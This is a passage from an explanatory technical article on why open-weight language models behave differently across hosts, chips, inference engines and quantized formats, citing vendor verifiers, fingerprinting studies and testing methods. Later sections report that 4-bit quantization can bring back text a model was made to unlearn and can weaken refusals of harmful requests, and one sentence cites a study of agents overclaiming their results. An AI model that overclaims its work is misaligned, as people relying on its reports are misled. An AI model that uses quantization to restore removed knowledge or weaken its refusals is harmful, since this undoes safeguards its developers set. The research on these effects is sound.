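Testing for an intermittent defect can also suppress it. One of Ma and colleagues' machines made errors at every step in one experiment but very rarely in another, where constant comparisons with the healthy machine kept its chips less busy.

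OpenAI had similar trouble with a data service that ChatGPT uses for searches. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes crashes that no software bug seemed able to cause. Bronson's team at first ruled out hardware because the crashes occurred in several regions and on several types of machine. They then analysed every crash from the previous year and found two causes. An 18-year-old bug in a software library caused some of the crashes. The others all came from one region and began on a clear date, and the team traced them to a single physical computer.

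Several weeks of stress tests failed to reproduce the error, but the crashes stopped once OpenAI took that computer out of service. This is good evidence of a defect, although it does not identify the faulty part. The crashes gave the team a clear signal to investigate, whereas a language model usually keeps generating text when the chip running it gets one number wrong.

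## One open-weight model served by many companies

Anthropic could trace the faults in Claude because it had access to the servers. People who use an open-weight model usually don't. The developer of such a model publishes the weights, and other companies, called hosts here, run it and sell access. Running it privately can be expensive. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, cite the deployment guide for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in which the smallest installation for one common setup has 16 GPUs. (Moonshot has since released newer models, K3 and K3.1 Pro, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.)

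In 2025 Moonshot AI published a test for companies that host its K2 model. *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* explains that it did so because the model's performance was inconsistent across hosts and customers had no easy way to check it. Moonshot competes with these hosts by selling access to K2 itself, and the test uses Moonshot's own service as the standard. But the test is open source, so a host that doubts its result can repeat it.

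### What can differ when the weights are the same

| Difference between hosts | What it changes | Is it a hardware effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling settings | How the software picks a token from the model's probabilities | No |
| Chat template | The text that the model receives | No |
| Cache bug | The stored data about earlier tokens | Usually not, although a bug may appear only on some chips |
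| Reduced precision | The rounding of weights or calculations | Partly: the number format belongs to the computing environment, but the host chooses it |
| Kernels | The order of additions, and so the rounding | Yes |

Hosts can also differ in how much text they accept. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied 29 hosts, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3/R1, and found that context length, speed and error handling varied much more than price. They did not compare answer quality.

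Sampling settings explain a large part of the trouble with K2. In Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company says that it investigated users' reports of odd benchmark scores and traced "a significant portion" of them to misused settings. The most important setting is the temperature T, which divides every logit z before the software turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

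Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905* page recommends a temperature of 0.6, but the later reasoning version, K2 Thinking, needs 1.0. If a host kept the old value for the new model, the model would explore fewer alternatives in its reasoning, whatever chip it ran on. For example, if two tokens compete and their logits are 2 apart, the less likely one has a probability of 12% at a temperature of 1.0 but only 3% at 0.6.

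Moonshot responded by enforcing a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p threshold of 0.95 in its own service's thinking mode. The service also checks that each new request includes the model's earlier reasoning. Wrong settings did not explain every problem, however. Moonshot later saw a stark difference between its service and another host's on one benchmark, tested other hosts, and found such differences were widespread.

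### Tool calls at ten services

The first verifier focuses on tool calls, the structured messages a model uses to make other software do something, such as search the web. It sends 4,000 requests to a host and checks whether the model calls a tool on the same requests as it does in Moonshot's service, and whether each call is valid, meaning it follows the format the tool requires.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* includes these results for K2 Thinking from 15 November 2025. SGLang and vLLM are inference engines rather than hosts.

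| Service or engine | Tool calls | Valid calls | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,958 | 1,958 | 100% |
| Moonshot AI Turbo | 1,984 | 1,984 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,703 | 1,703 | 100% |
| InfiniAI | 1,827 | 1,825 | 99.89% |
| SiliconFlow | 2,119 | 2,097 | 98.96% |
| GMICloud | 1,850 | 1,775 | 95.95% |
| AtlasCloud | 1,878 | 1,798 | 95.74% |
| SGLang | 1,874 | 1,790 | 95.52% |
| vLLM | 2,128 | 1,856 | 87.22% |
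| Parasail | 2,108 | 1,837 | 87.14% |

For the first measure, Moonshot reports only that every service below the top row scored 73% or higher. The documentation for a testing tool, EvalScope's *k2 verifier*, describes this score as an F1. If a host makes a calls, Moonshot's service makes b, and they both call a tool on m of the same requests, then

F1 = 2m / (a + b).

Fireworks shows why both measures are necessary. All 1,703 of its tool calls were valid, but Moonshot's main service made 1,958. Even if Moonshot's service also called a tool on every request where Fireworks did, Fireworks's F1 could be no higher than 2 × 1,703 / (1,703 + 1,958), or 93%.

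A score of 73% is a lenient standard. A host that made exactly 1,958 calls could reach it by matching Moonshot's service on about 1,430 of them, and the two would differ on whether to call a tool for more than 1,000 of the 4,000 requests. But the model's randomness limits how strict the standard can be. At a temperature of 1.0, Moonshot's own service would presumably produce different results for some requests if it received them twice.

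An earlier version of the test compared only totals, such as the number of calls and errors, so two services could look identical while calling tools on different requests. SourcePulse's summary of the project, *K2-Vendor-Verifier by MoonshotAI*, lists similarity scores from that version for the older K2-0905, ranging from 92.87% for NovitaAI to 48.93% for AtlasCloud. These scores can't show whether AtlasCloud had improved by November, because both the model and the measure had changed.

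### How an engineer repaired K2 on vLLM

None of these scores identifies a cause. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer found the causes in vLLM. When the engineer ran the 4,000 requests through K2-0905 on vLLM, the model made 248 tool calls, of which 218 were valid. Moonshot's service had made 1,286 on the same requests, all valid.

The first fault was in the chat template, which turns a conversation into a single text with markers for each speaker. When the engineer filled in the template outside vLLM and sent the finished text to a lower-level interface, most of the failures disappeared. The model was the same, so the problem had to be in how vLLM prepared the prompt.

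K2's template adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn only when instructed to. For security, vLLM passes on only the instructions that a template's code explicitly declares. K2's code accepted this one without declaring it, so vLLM silently dropped it. The prompt therefore ended after the user's message, and the model often continued the text instead of answering.

A second fault affected conversations that already contained tool calls. When an earlier message had no text, vLLM replaced the empty text with a list containing an empty item. The template expected plain text, so it wrote the list into the prompt as programming code.

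The third was in the parser, the part of vLLM that reads tool calls in the model's output. K2's format for a call's label is "functions.search:2", but the model sometimes wrote "search:2", especially when the conversation contained labels from another system. When the parser found no full stop in the label, it discarded the whole call. Moonshot's service avoids this by rewriting old labels before passing them to the model.

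After Moonshot corrected the template, K2 on vLLM made 1,325 tool calls and reached an F1 of 83.57%. The article's table lists 1,007 valid calls (76%), while its text gives 971. On either count, the number of valid calls more than quadrupled, although the valid share fell from 88%.

Most of the remaining errors seem to have been calls to tools that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents these with a component called the Enforcer that restricts the model to the tools in the request. vLLM had no equivalent at the time. The host Groq was working on a similar restriction, which one of its employees expected to resolve a customer's errors with K2 (Groq, *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*).

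The perfect score of Moonshot's service therefore comes partly from software around the model. A host could run the published weights without any error and still score lower. The repair raised the number of valid calls from 218 to about 1,000 without changing the chip, number format or kernel.

### The six checks of the Kimi Vendor Verifier

In 2026, alongside the K2.6 model, Moonshot released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier. Moonshot AI chose each part to expose a particular kind of fault:

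| Check | What the model or host has to do | Fault it is meant to expose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Enforce the required temperature, top-p and other settings | Wrong sampling settings |
| OCRBench | Read text in images (takes about five minutes) | A broken image pipeline |
| MMMU Pro | Answer questions about varied images | Wrong preparation of images |
| AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics with very long answers | Cache bugs and damage from quantization |
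| K2VV ToolCall | Call tools at the right time and in the right format | Wrong templates, parsers and other tool-call faults |
| SWE-bench | Repair real software over many steps | Faults that build up in a long task |

A host must pass the pre-verification before the benchmarks begin. Otherwise, a wrong temperature setting could lower every later score and look like damage from low precision.

The AIME check is the most likely of the six to catch an effect of number formats or kernels. It allows answers of up to 98,304 tokens, which is long enough to reveal a cache bug that begins only after 20,000 tokens. Moonshot's service averages 98.4% over 960 answers, 32 for each of the 30 problems. A host that scored two points lower would probably have a real fault. But you couldn't tell from a low score alone whether the cause was the cache, the number format, or something else, such as the host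 cutting off long answers.

The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs each, or about 240 GPU-hours. Outsiders can't repeat all of it because Moonshot has not released the SWE-bench part, which depends on the company's own sandbox. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can test them before customers use them, and works with the developers of vLLM and SGLang to fix faults in those engines.

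### OpenAI's gpt-oss models

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models had similar problems within days of their release in August 2025. Liang (2025), in *GPT-OSS Provider Evaluation*, reports that Romain Huet of OpenAI confirmed that correctness could vary a bit between hosts. The testing firm Artificial Analysis then ran the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, on AIME 2025 32 times at each host. Willison (2025) gives the median scores in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*:

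| Host | First results | Results by 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, DeepInfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |

A Microsoft employee attributed Azure's low score to an old version of vLLM that ignored the setting for reasoning effort, so every request used medium effort instead of high. Updating the software raised the score by 13 points. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, so it was probably not running the original weights.

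Cerebras and Groq both run models on chips of their own design, and their medians matched the best of the other hosts. So a very different chip doesn't necessarily lower a model's score. But medians on 30 problems are too coarse to show whether individual answers changed.

Comparisons that change the chip and the software together are harder to interpret. In *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, ndurner describes security tests of the smaller gpt-oss-20b in which results sometimes differed by 10 points or more between an H100 GPU running vLLM and an RTX 5090 running a different inference program. Given the Azure case, the software is at least as plausible a cause as the GPU.

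Results still differed between hosts in 2026. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) ran a DeepSeek model as an agent 50 times at each of two hosts. The agent missed 61% of the "needles" (details it was supposed to find) at Baidu and 42% at Novita. The paper treats its combined result as describing a mixture of hosts rather than the model alone.

### What the outputs reveal about the system

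A customer can learn something about the system running a model from its text output alone. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) set up 30 systems from four inference engines, six attention backends (the software that computes attention) and three NVIDIA GPUs (the H100, the A100 and the smaller L4). They ran three small language models on all 30 and trained a classifier to identify each component from the answers.

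The method looks for prompts with tiny margins. For example, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, and compared the probability of "Yes" on three systems:

| Engine | Attention backend | GPU | Probability of "Yes" | Logit of "Yes" minus logit of "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang | FlashAttention | A100 | 0.3775 | −0.50 |
| SGLang | FlashInfer | H100 | 0.4999 | 0.00 |
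| TensorRT-LLM | FlashInfer | H100 | 0.5622 | +0.25 |

The last column is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities. Its round numbers are consistent with the coarse steps of bf16, the format the models used. The last two systems have the same GPU and attention backend, so changing the engine alone was enough to move the answer from a tie to "Yes".

Other prompts tested different stages of the computation. Some asked the model to recall a rare string of characters or find a number in a long text, and others asked it to repeat a sentence 100 times, which makes the engine reuse its cache. At temperature zero, the classifier identified every component correctly, and 113 prompts were enough. With random sampling it did worse, even with 50 answers to each prompt:

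| Component | Random guess | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| Attention backend | 17% | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% |
| GPU | 33% | 100% | 78% | 59% | 58% |

The classifier could achieve a perfect result because each system repeats its own answers at temperature zero, so it only has to match them to a stored set. In practice, a customer would also have to know the model, the system prompt and preferably the temperature. When the temperature differed from the training temperature, accuracy for the GPU fell to between 34% and 42%, hardly better than guessing. A batch size absent from the training data had less effect for Qwen2.5-7B (97% accuracy for the GPU) than for Qwen3-4B (68%).

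The customer also needs a working copy of every system that the host might be using. This is affordable for a model with 3 to 7 billion parameters, but for K2 it could mean renting 16 GPUs of each type and trying every engine on them. The classifier can also only output labels from its training set, so it would mislabel an unfamiliar chip as a familiar one. Because the prompts are selected for near-ties, recognising an A100 does not show that its answers are worse.

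A customer can test whether a host's outputs match those of a trusted service without identifying the GPU. Wu and colleagues sent each of 12 fixed prompts 50 times to DeepSeek's own service and to six other hosts, and measured how far the frequencies of the answers differed from the official probabilities. On their scale, where zero means no difference, DeepSeek's service scored −0.0007 and the other six scored between 0.12 and 0.57, all far more than chance would explain.

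This test can't identify which component is responsible for a difference. The host with the smallest difference, DeepInfra, was the one labeled as using an 8-bit format, so a large difference is not a reliable sign of low precision. The differences also had little relation to the hosts' accuracy on a set of difficult science questions.

A dishonest host could also recognise published test prompts, answer them with the genuine model and send all other requests to a cheaper one. Wu and colleagues note that keeping the prompts secret only delays this, because the host sees each prompt when it arrives.

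## Models converted to lower numerical precision

A host may store an open-weight model in fewer bits to save money, but an engineer who moves a model to a smaller machine often has to do so to fit the model in memory. Seven billion weights take up 14 GB at 16 bits each, which is too much for a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, but only about 3.5 GB at 4 bits each. Conversion can also speed up a model on newer accelerators, which do their fastest arithmetic in 8-bit or 4-bit formats.

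Quantization changes the stored weights, whereas in the other cases the weights stayed the same and the machine handled them differently. If w is the original list of weights and Q is the rounding rule, a machine that used to compute f(x; w) now computes f(x; Q(w)). Every machine that loads the converted file gets the same altered weights. Batch-invariant kernels can make the converted model's answers repeatable, but they can't restore the original model's answers.

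### Rounding to 4-bit levels

Four bits can represent 16 whole numbers. The usual approach is to divide the weights into groups, store one scale Δ for each group, and round every weight to a whole number of steps:

Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ).

A common rule for N bits sets the scale by the largest weight in the group:

Δ = max|w| / (2^(N−1) − 1).

For 4 bits the divisor is 7. A group with the weights 0.70, 0.32, −0.18 and 0.04 therefore has a scale of 0.1, and the file stores them as 7, 3, −2 and 0. If the group also contains an outlier of 2.80, the scale rises to 0.4:

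| Original weight | After rounding, without the outlier | After rounding, with the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.32 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| −0.18 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.80 | not in the group | 2.8 |

The outlier keeps its exact value, but the largest possible error for the other weights grows from 0.05 to 0.2. With 8 bits the divisor is 127, so even with the outlier no weight is off by more than about 0.011.

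Smaller groups require more scales, but an outlier then makes rounding coarser for fewer values. Two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, also run sample text through the model to reduce the effect of rounding on its output. GPTQ adjusts weights to compensate for rounding errors, and AWQ chooses scales that protect the most influential weights. Both are forms of post-training quantization, which converts a trained model with little or no retraining.

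### Accuracy and long reasoning

Converting a model to 8 bits usually has little effect on its performance. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of versions of Llama-2-7B to the nearest level and asked the models questions from MUSE, a benchmark based on news articles and the Harry Potter books. On news, the score was 55.2 at 16 bits, 56.6 at 8 bits and 49.7 at 4 bits. On material related to the books, it was 69.6 at 16 bits, 64.2 at 8 bits and 51.1 at 4 bits.

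Other 4-bit models lose less. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for two modified versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. One scored 60% at full precision, 59% at 8 bits and 56% at 4 bits, and the other scored 46% at all three precisions. The four-point drop means that at least 4% of the answers went from right to wrong. Many more answers than that can change while the score stays similar or equal, because changes from wrong to right offset changes from right to wrong.

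*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) recommends two settings as lossless for models that reason at length. One uses 8 bits for both the weights and the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes). The other uses 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations. Quantization hurt performance more on harder tasks and in models trained with reinforcement learning.

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that in up to 52% of quantized models' failures, the model wrote the correct answer at an intermediate step and then abandoned it. The researchers gave quantized and full-precision models the same partial solutions and compared their probabilities for the next token. The words with the largest average differences included "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which start a new line of reasoning. The 52% is a share of all failures, and some quantization settings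 cause hardly any extra failures.

### Rarer languages

Most tests of quantized models use English, as *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, and can miss larger losses in other languages. Marie and Fujita (2025), in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, compared four quantization methods on 55 languages, using five models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Four-bit versions often translated widely used languages as well as the originals, especially when the model was large. Translation quality fell significantly for languages with little training data, most of all at 2 bits.

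Small models are more vulnerable to this conversion. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (Thomas, 2026) used GPTQ to convert models with fewer than 4 billion parameters to 3 bits. Their ability to predict text worsened two to four times as much in other languages as in English. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026) tested 4-bit versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 in eight languages on two benchmarks, MMLU Pro X Lite and Global PIQA. In some languages the models stopped producing valid answers, while some subjects showed almost no loss.

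Some conversion methods use sample text to decide which weights get more bits, so an English sample might leave too few bits for weights that matter for Norwegian. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found no such bias for one widely used family of methods. Marie and Fujita found that a sample in the matching language helped mainly at very low precision. A developer who uses 4 bits therefore can't rely on a better sample to fix poor performance in a particular language.

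### Refusal of harmful requests

The evidence on refusals is less consistent. *Silent Alarm* (2026) summarises earlier work in which quantization usually made models less safe but sometimes made them refuse more often, and moderate 4-bit quantization could improve trustworthiness. More refusals aren't necessarily an improvement, since a model may also start to reject harmless requests that sound dangerous.

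*Q-resafe* (2025) tests safety by giving a model the same harmful instructions before and after quantization and counting how often it complies. A rise in compliance could be specific to quantization, or any disturbance of the same size might have caused it. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) investigates this by comparing quantized chat models with copies given matched perturbations instead. The cause affects which remedy to choose, but the risk to users is the same.

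### Forgotten text that came back

Quantization can also undo a deliberate change to a model, such as machine unlearning. Unlearning adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if certain texts had never been in its training data. A company might do this after a copyright claim or a request to delete personal data, because retraining the model without those texts would cost too much.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, applied two unlearning methods to MUSE models that had memorised the news articles or the Harry Potter novels. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse to make the unwanted text less probable. Negative preference optimization (NPO) does this more gently. Used alone, both methods erased the knowledge the models were supposed to keep. The researchers therefore also combined each method with either further training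 on the material to keep or a penalty for changing the model's predictions on it.

They then converted the models by simple rounding. To measure memorisation, they gave each model the beginning of a passage and scored how closely its continuation matched the real text, from 0 to 100. These are the scores for the novels:

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
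| Gradient ascent with further training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent with prediction penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with further training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO with prediction penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | not listed | 13.6 |

The last row shows that 4-bit rounding does not raise the score by itself. On the news articles, GPTQ and AWQ restored about as much text as simple rounding did.

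Zhang and colleagues report that, across the methods with safeguards, models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. The 83% figure seems to be measured against the quantized original. For gradient ascent with the prediction penalty, the reported figure is 89%, which is 75.6 divided by 85.3. Measured against the full-precision original, it would be 76%.

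### Why small changes disappear

Unlearning methods change the weights as little as possible to protect the rest of the model. MUSE uses a peak learning rate of 0.00001, while the original training of Llama 3 8B used 0.0003.

Suppose unlearning moves the weight of 0.32 in the example above to 0.33. With a 4-bit scale of 0.1, both values round to 0.3, so the change disappears. With 8 bits the scale is about 0.0055, and the two values round to different levels. In general,

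Q(w + δ) = Q(w)

whenever the old weight w and the new weight w + δ lie in the same rounding interval. If this happens to nearly all the weights, the converted model is almost identical to a converted copy of the original, which still remembers the novels.

Some small changes survive rounding, because a weight close to a boundary can cross it. If the levels are 0.1 apart and the weights are spread evenly between them, a change of 0.01 moves about one weight in ten to the next level, a jump of 0.1. The average change is still 0.01, but it is mixed with much larger rounding errors. This simple calculation suggests that lost changes may not be the whole explanation.

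In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) shifted an unlearned model's weights in random directions and found that this disrupted its forgetting far more than its other knowledge. Rounding errors too small to do much harm to the rest of the model can therefore undo the unlearning.

### When quantization brings little back

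Later experiments have not always reproduced the effect. Abitante and colleagues accept that lost changes explain it, but their baselines show little recovery. With NPO and the prediction penalty, the score for reciting the novels fell from 51.4 at full precision to 38.7 at 4 bits. That model had forgotten much less before the conversion, so it had less to recover.

Fan and colleagues found that, after unlearning with NPO, quantizing a model to 4 bits raised its score on MUSE's questions about the Harry Potter novels from 2.1 to 30.3. But on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, the NPO model scored 28% at every precision. The results may differ because MUSE starts by training a model to memorise the text, whereas WMDP tests knowledge that the model already had.

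A low score after conversion can also be misleading. With RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal representation of unwanted text, the model's score on the novels fell from 24.4 to 8.2 at 4 bits. Its score on the material it was meant to keep also fell, from 59.6 to 25.8, so the model had got worse at answering questions in general.

### Unlearning that survives conversion

The most direct remedy is to make larger changes to fewer weights. Zhang and colleagues' method, SURE, raises the learning rate but updates only the parts of the model most closely linked to the unwanted text. For gradient ascent with the prediction penalty, SURE cut the 4-bit recitation score from 75.6 to 16.4, but it also cut the score on the material the model was meant to keep from 51.3 to 35.5. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) describes a method that likewise concentrates updates in selected layers.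 In Llama-3.2-1B, a larger share of its weight changes reached half a 4-bit step than with methods that update the whole model.

Abitante and colleagues freeze the original weights, train a small set of added weights at a higher learning rate, and merge the two before rounding. At 4 bits, gradient ascent with the prediction penalty then scored 0.1 for recitation of the novels and 0 on questions about them. Its score on the material it was meant to keep fell from 62.2 before conversion to 50.3 after, close to the original model's 51.1 at 4 bits. The same method hardly worked on the news articles, where the recitation score was 52.3 even before conversion.

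In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Less of the removed text came back after 4-bit GPTQ quantization when the optimizer used only the sign of each update. Removal withstood quantization even better with an optimizer that estimated the gradient from random trial steps, but this optimizer damaged the model's other knowledge. Alternating it with an ordinary optimizer gave a better balance between withstanding quantization and preserving other knowledge.

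### Training with the rounding included

Quantization-aware training simulates the low-precision format during training. The training program keeps a full-precision copy of each weight but computes the model's output with the rounded value. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so an exact gradient would never change the weights. The program therefore usually calculates the update as if rounding had a slope of 1 and applies it to the full-precision copy.

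With a scale of 0.1, a weight stored as 0.32 is rounded to 0.3. If several updates raise the stored value to 0.36, it is rounded to 0.4. Small updates can add up in the stored value, but they affect the training loss only when they change the rounded value.

Wang and colleagues use a limited form of this for unlearning. They simulate rounding only in the weights where forgetting is most fragile, about 0.1% of the total, and update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. On the news articles, using gradient ascent with the prediction penalty, their 4-bit model scored 22.2 for recitation and 38.9 on the material to keep. SURE scored 19.3 and 32.5, so their model retained more useful knowledge but recited slightly more of the text it was meant to forget.

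Quantization-aware training protects only against the kind of rounding it simulates. A different group size or rule for setting the scale produces different errors, although Wang and colleagues' method also reduced recovery with GPTQ and AWQ. The training also covers only the behaviour that its data exercise. A model trained to answer English questions with 4-bit weights may still lose its ability to answer in Bangla or to refuse harmful requests.

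Testing the full-precision model can't establish how the converted one will behave, because many different sets of weights round to the same 4-bit file. Two models can behave differently in every full-precision test and become identical after conversion. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a model treated with gradient ascent and the prediction penalty scored 13.0 for recitation at full precision, slightly better than the 14.3 of a model that had never seen the novels. The 8-bit version would have passed the same test, but the 4-bit version scored 75.6. A test of general quality would not have revealed the problem either, since the score on the material to be kept rose from 33.7 to 51.3 after conversion to 4 bits.

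## Tests that show whether a model depends on its hardware

A model needs retesting after it is converted to fewer bits, and also after it moves to a new chip with its weights unchanged. Comparing the old and new environments item by item works best in steps, each of which rules out a cause that could make the next step's results hard to interpret.

### Freeze the inputs and repeat the run

The tester first saves the inputs in the form the model receives, which is pixels for an image model and token IDs for a language model. Otherwise, a difference between image decoders can look like an effect of the chip, as in the phone study.

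Before each run, the tester compares hashes to check that the weights and inputs haven't changed. Zhang and Chu (2026) did this in *Same Model, Different People*, which tested whether a model makes the same decisions about people on different hardware. Their models predicted income, employment, mortgage approval and hospital readmission on CPUs and on GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD and Apple.

The tester then runs the inputs at least twice on the old machine, in separate processes, without changing anything. Any difference between these runs is the machine's own variation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty repeated their single-request runs in this way and got no flips in any valid run, so they could attribute later flips to the batch size. Huawei's *Logits Collection and Comparison*, a guide for its Ascend chips, also recommends saving the reference logits twice and comparing them. Two runs may not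 be enough. In Zhang and Chu's study, a language model with 24 billion parameters made identical decisions in two bf16 runs on vLLM, but a third run changed four of them.

### Make a reference run at higher precision

If two machines disagree, a tester can compare both with a reference run in fp32, or in the 64-bit format fp64, to see which is closer to exact arithmetic. Zhang and Chu used fp64 as the reference for a language model with 4 billion parameters. Switching to fp32 changed none of the model's 204,204 decisions on any of three GPUs, so fp32 would have worked equally well.

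AWS's *vLLM Neuron Logit Validation Design* describes a test for Amazon's Trainium chips that compares logits from an fp32 run, an ordinary bf16 run and a run on the chip. The bf16 run shows how much error the number format alone causes. If its logits are typically off by 0.04 and the chip's by 0.05, rounding is a plausible explanation, but if the chip's are off by 2, something else is wrong. AWS lets a chip exceed the fixed error limits if its errors over all prompts are within normal bf16 noise. An overall figure can hide one very wrong answer, so the tester should also look at the worst prompt.

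The reference run must use the precision on its label. TensorFlow, for example, multiplies fp32 matrices in TF32 by default on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100's generation onwards. TF32 is a faster mode that rounds the inputs of each multiplication to 10 stored binary digits. Using TF32 changed 41 of the smaller model's decisions on an H100. Zhang and Chu checked which mode was running by multiplying a small test matrix before scoring and comparing the result with fp64. The error in TF32 was more than a hundred times the error in true fp32.

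A reference can also be wrong because the software that produced it loaded the model incorrectly. *A Modern Multimodal Assistant on a 6 GB 2011 GPU* (2026) reports that a general-purpose loader left out the model's output layer without warning. The mistake came to light because every "token" in the reference had a number below 1,024, although the model's vocabulary is far larger.

When a model is too large for a reference run, the tester can check parts of it. *Libtt* (2026), a compiler for Tenstorrent's chips, trained small models and selected layers for a few steps on both a CPU and the chips. The first losses agreed to at least three digits, and later ones to within about 1%. This is useful evidence about those layers, but it does not test the full-size model.

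### Change one factor at a time

The tester now changes the chip type, the number of chips, the batch size, the number format, the compiler and the library version, one at a time. Sometimes one change forces another. Du and colleagues could not repeat their bf16 comparison on NVIDIA's older T4 because it lacks native bf16 support. An engineer moving a bf16 model to a T4 should first switch to fp16 on the old GPU and then move the fp16 model, so that each step changes only one factor.

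Changing the chip and the inference engine together can be especially misleading. When Zhang and Chu moved the smaller model from an NVIDIA GPU to an AMD one and kept the same software, 31% of the people whose bf16 decision changed on either GPU had it changed on both. When they kept the NVIDIA GPU and switched engines, the overlap was only 19%. The engine therefore affected whose decisions changed at least as much as the chip's maker did.

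The compiler needs its own test because it can merge the same operations in different ways. *RLAX* (2025) describes how Google's JAX software merges a normalization step with the next operation during inference but not during training, which is enough to change bf16 results.

A test of batch size needs several text lengths. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how often a larger batch changed the margin in a small bf16 model:

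| Tokens in each text | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 53.8% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| 320 | 54.1% | 54.3% | 0% |
| 384 | 53.5% | 54.3% | 0% |
| 512 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A tester who used only 512-token texts would have concluded that batch size had no effect. The differences were presumably zero because the library happens to pick kernels with the same reduction order at those sizes.

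Repeating a comparison in fp32 helps to show whether rounding caused a difference in output. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), changing the batch size never changed a token in fp32. In bf16, the same change altered the first token of 2.1% of answers, and by the twentieth token, 25% of the pairs of answers differed.

Tests that change one thing at a time can miss faults that appear only under a combination of conditions, such as the Claude bug that occurred only on TPUs at certain batch sizes. The last run should therefore use the complete new environment.

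### Compare several kinds of output

Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*, ran Jais, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on an NVIDIA A100 and an AMD MI210. They compared the AMD results with the NVIDIA bf16 results, first with ordinary bf16 arithmetic on the AMD GPU and then with fp32 arithmetic:

| Agreement with the NVIDIA run | AMD, bf16 | AMD, fp32 |
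|---|---|---|
| Logits identical to the last bit | 9.3% | 11.2% |
| KL divergence (lower is closer) | 0.0071 | 0.0045 |
| Same five leading tokens in the same order | 66.5% | 71.6% |
| Whole response identical | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 60.9% | 61.0% |

The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If p is a token's probability on the reference machine and q its probability on the other, it is

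Σ p × (log p − log q),

summed over the vocabulary and averaged over positions. It fell by 37% in fp32, but a tester who looked only at identical bits or accuracy would have seen almost no effect.

The right measure depends on what the model is for. Fuadi and colleagues trained a small "student" model to imitate the probabilities of a larger one, OLMoE. When the larger model ran on the AMD GPU instead of the NVIDIA one, the student answered 431 MMLU questions differently (3.1%), though its accuracy changed by only 0.2 points. Reordering the training data had a much larger effect, changing 2,445 answers.

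Huawei suggests keeping KL divergence below 0.005 for bf16 and 0.0001 for fp16. Jais on the AMD GPU would fail the bf16 limit, although 93.5% of its responses matched. Those responses averaged only 12.5 tokens, however, and only about a third of OLMoE's 1,024-token responses matched. Such limits are therefore more useful for finding where to investigate than for deciding whether a model may be deployed.

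The final test compares the results that people will act on. When Zhang and Chu switched the larger model from fp32 to fp8 (8-bit floating point) on vLLM and kept the same threshold, it classified 54% of people as employed instead of 45%. The switch changed the weights and engine as well as the arithmetic, so the chip alone doesn't explain the difference.

### Score the same text before generating freely

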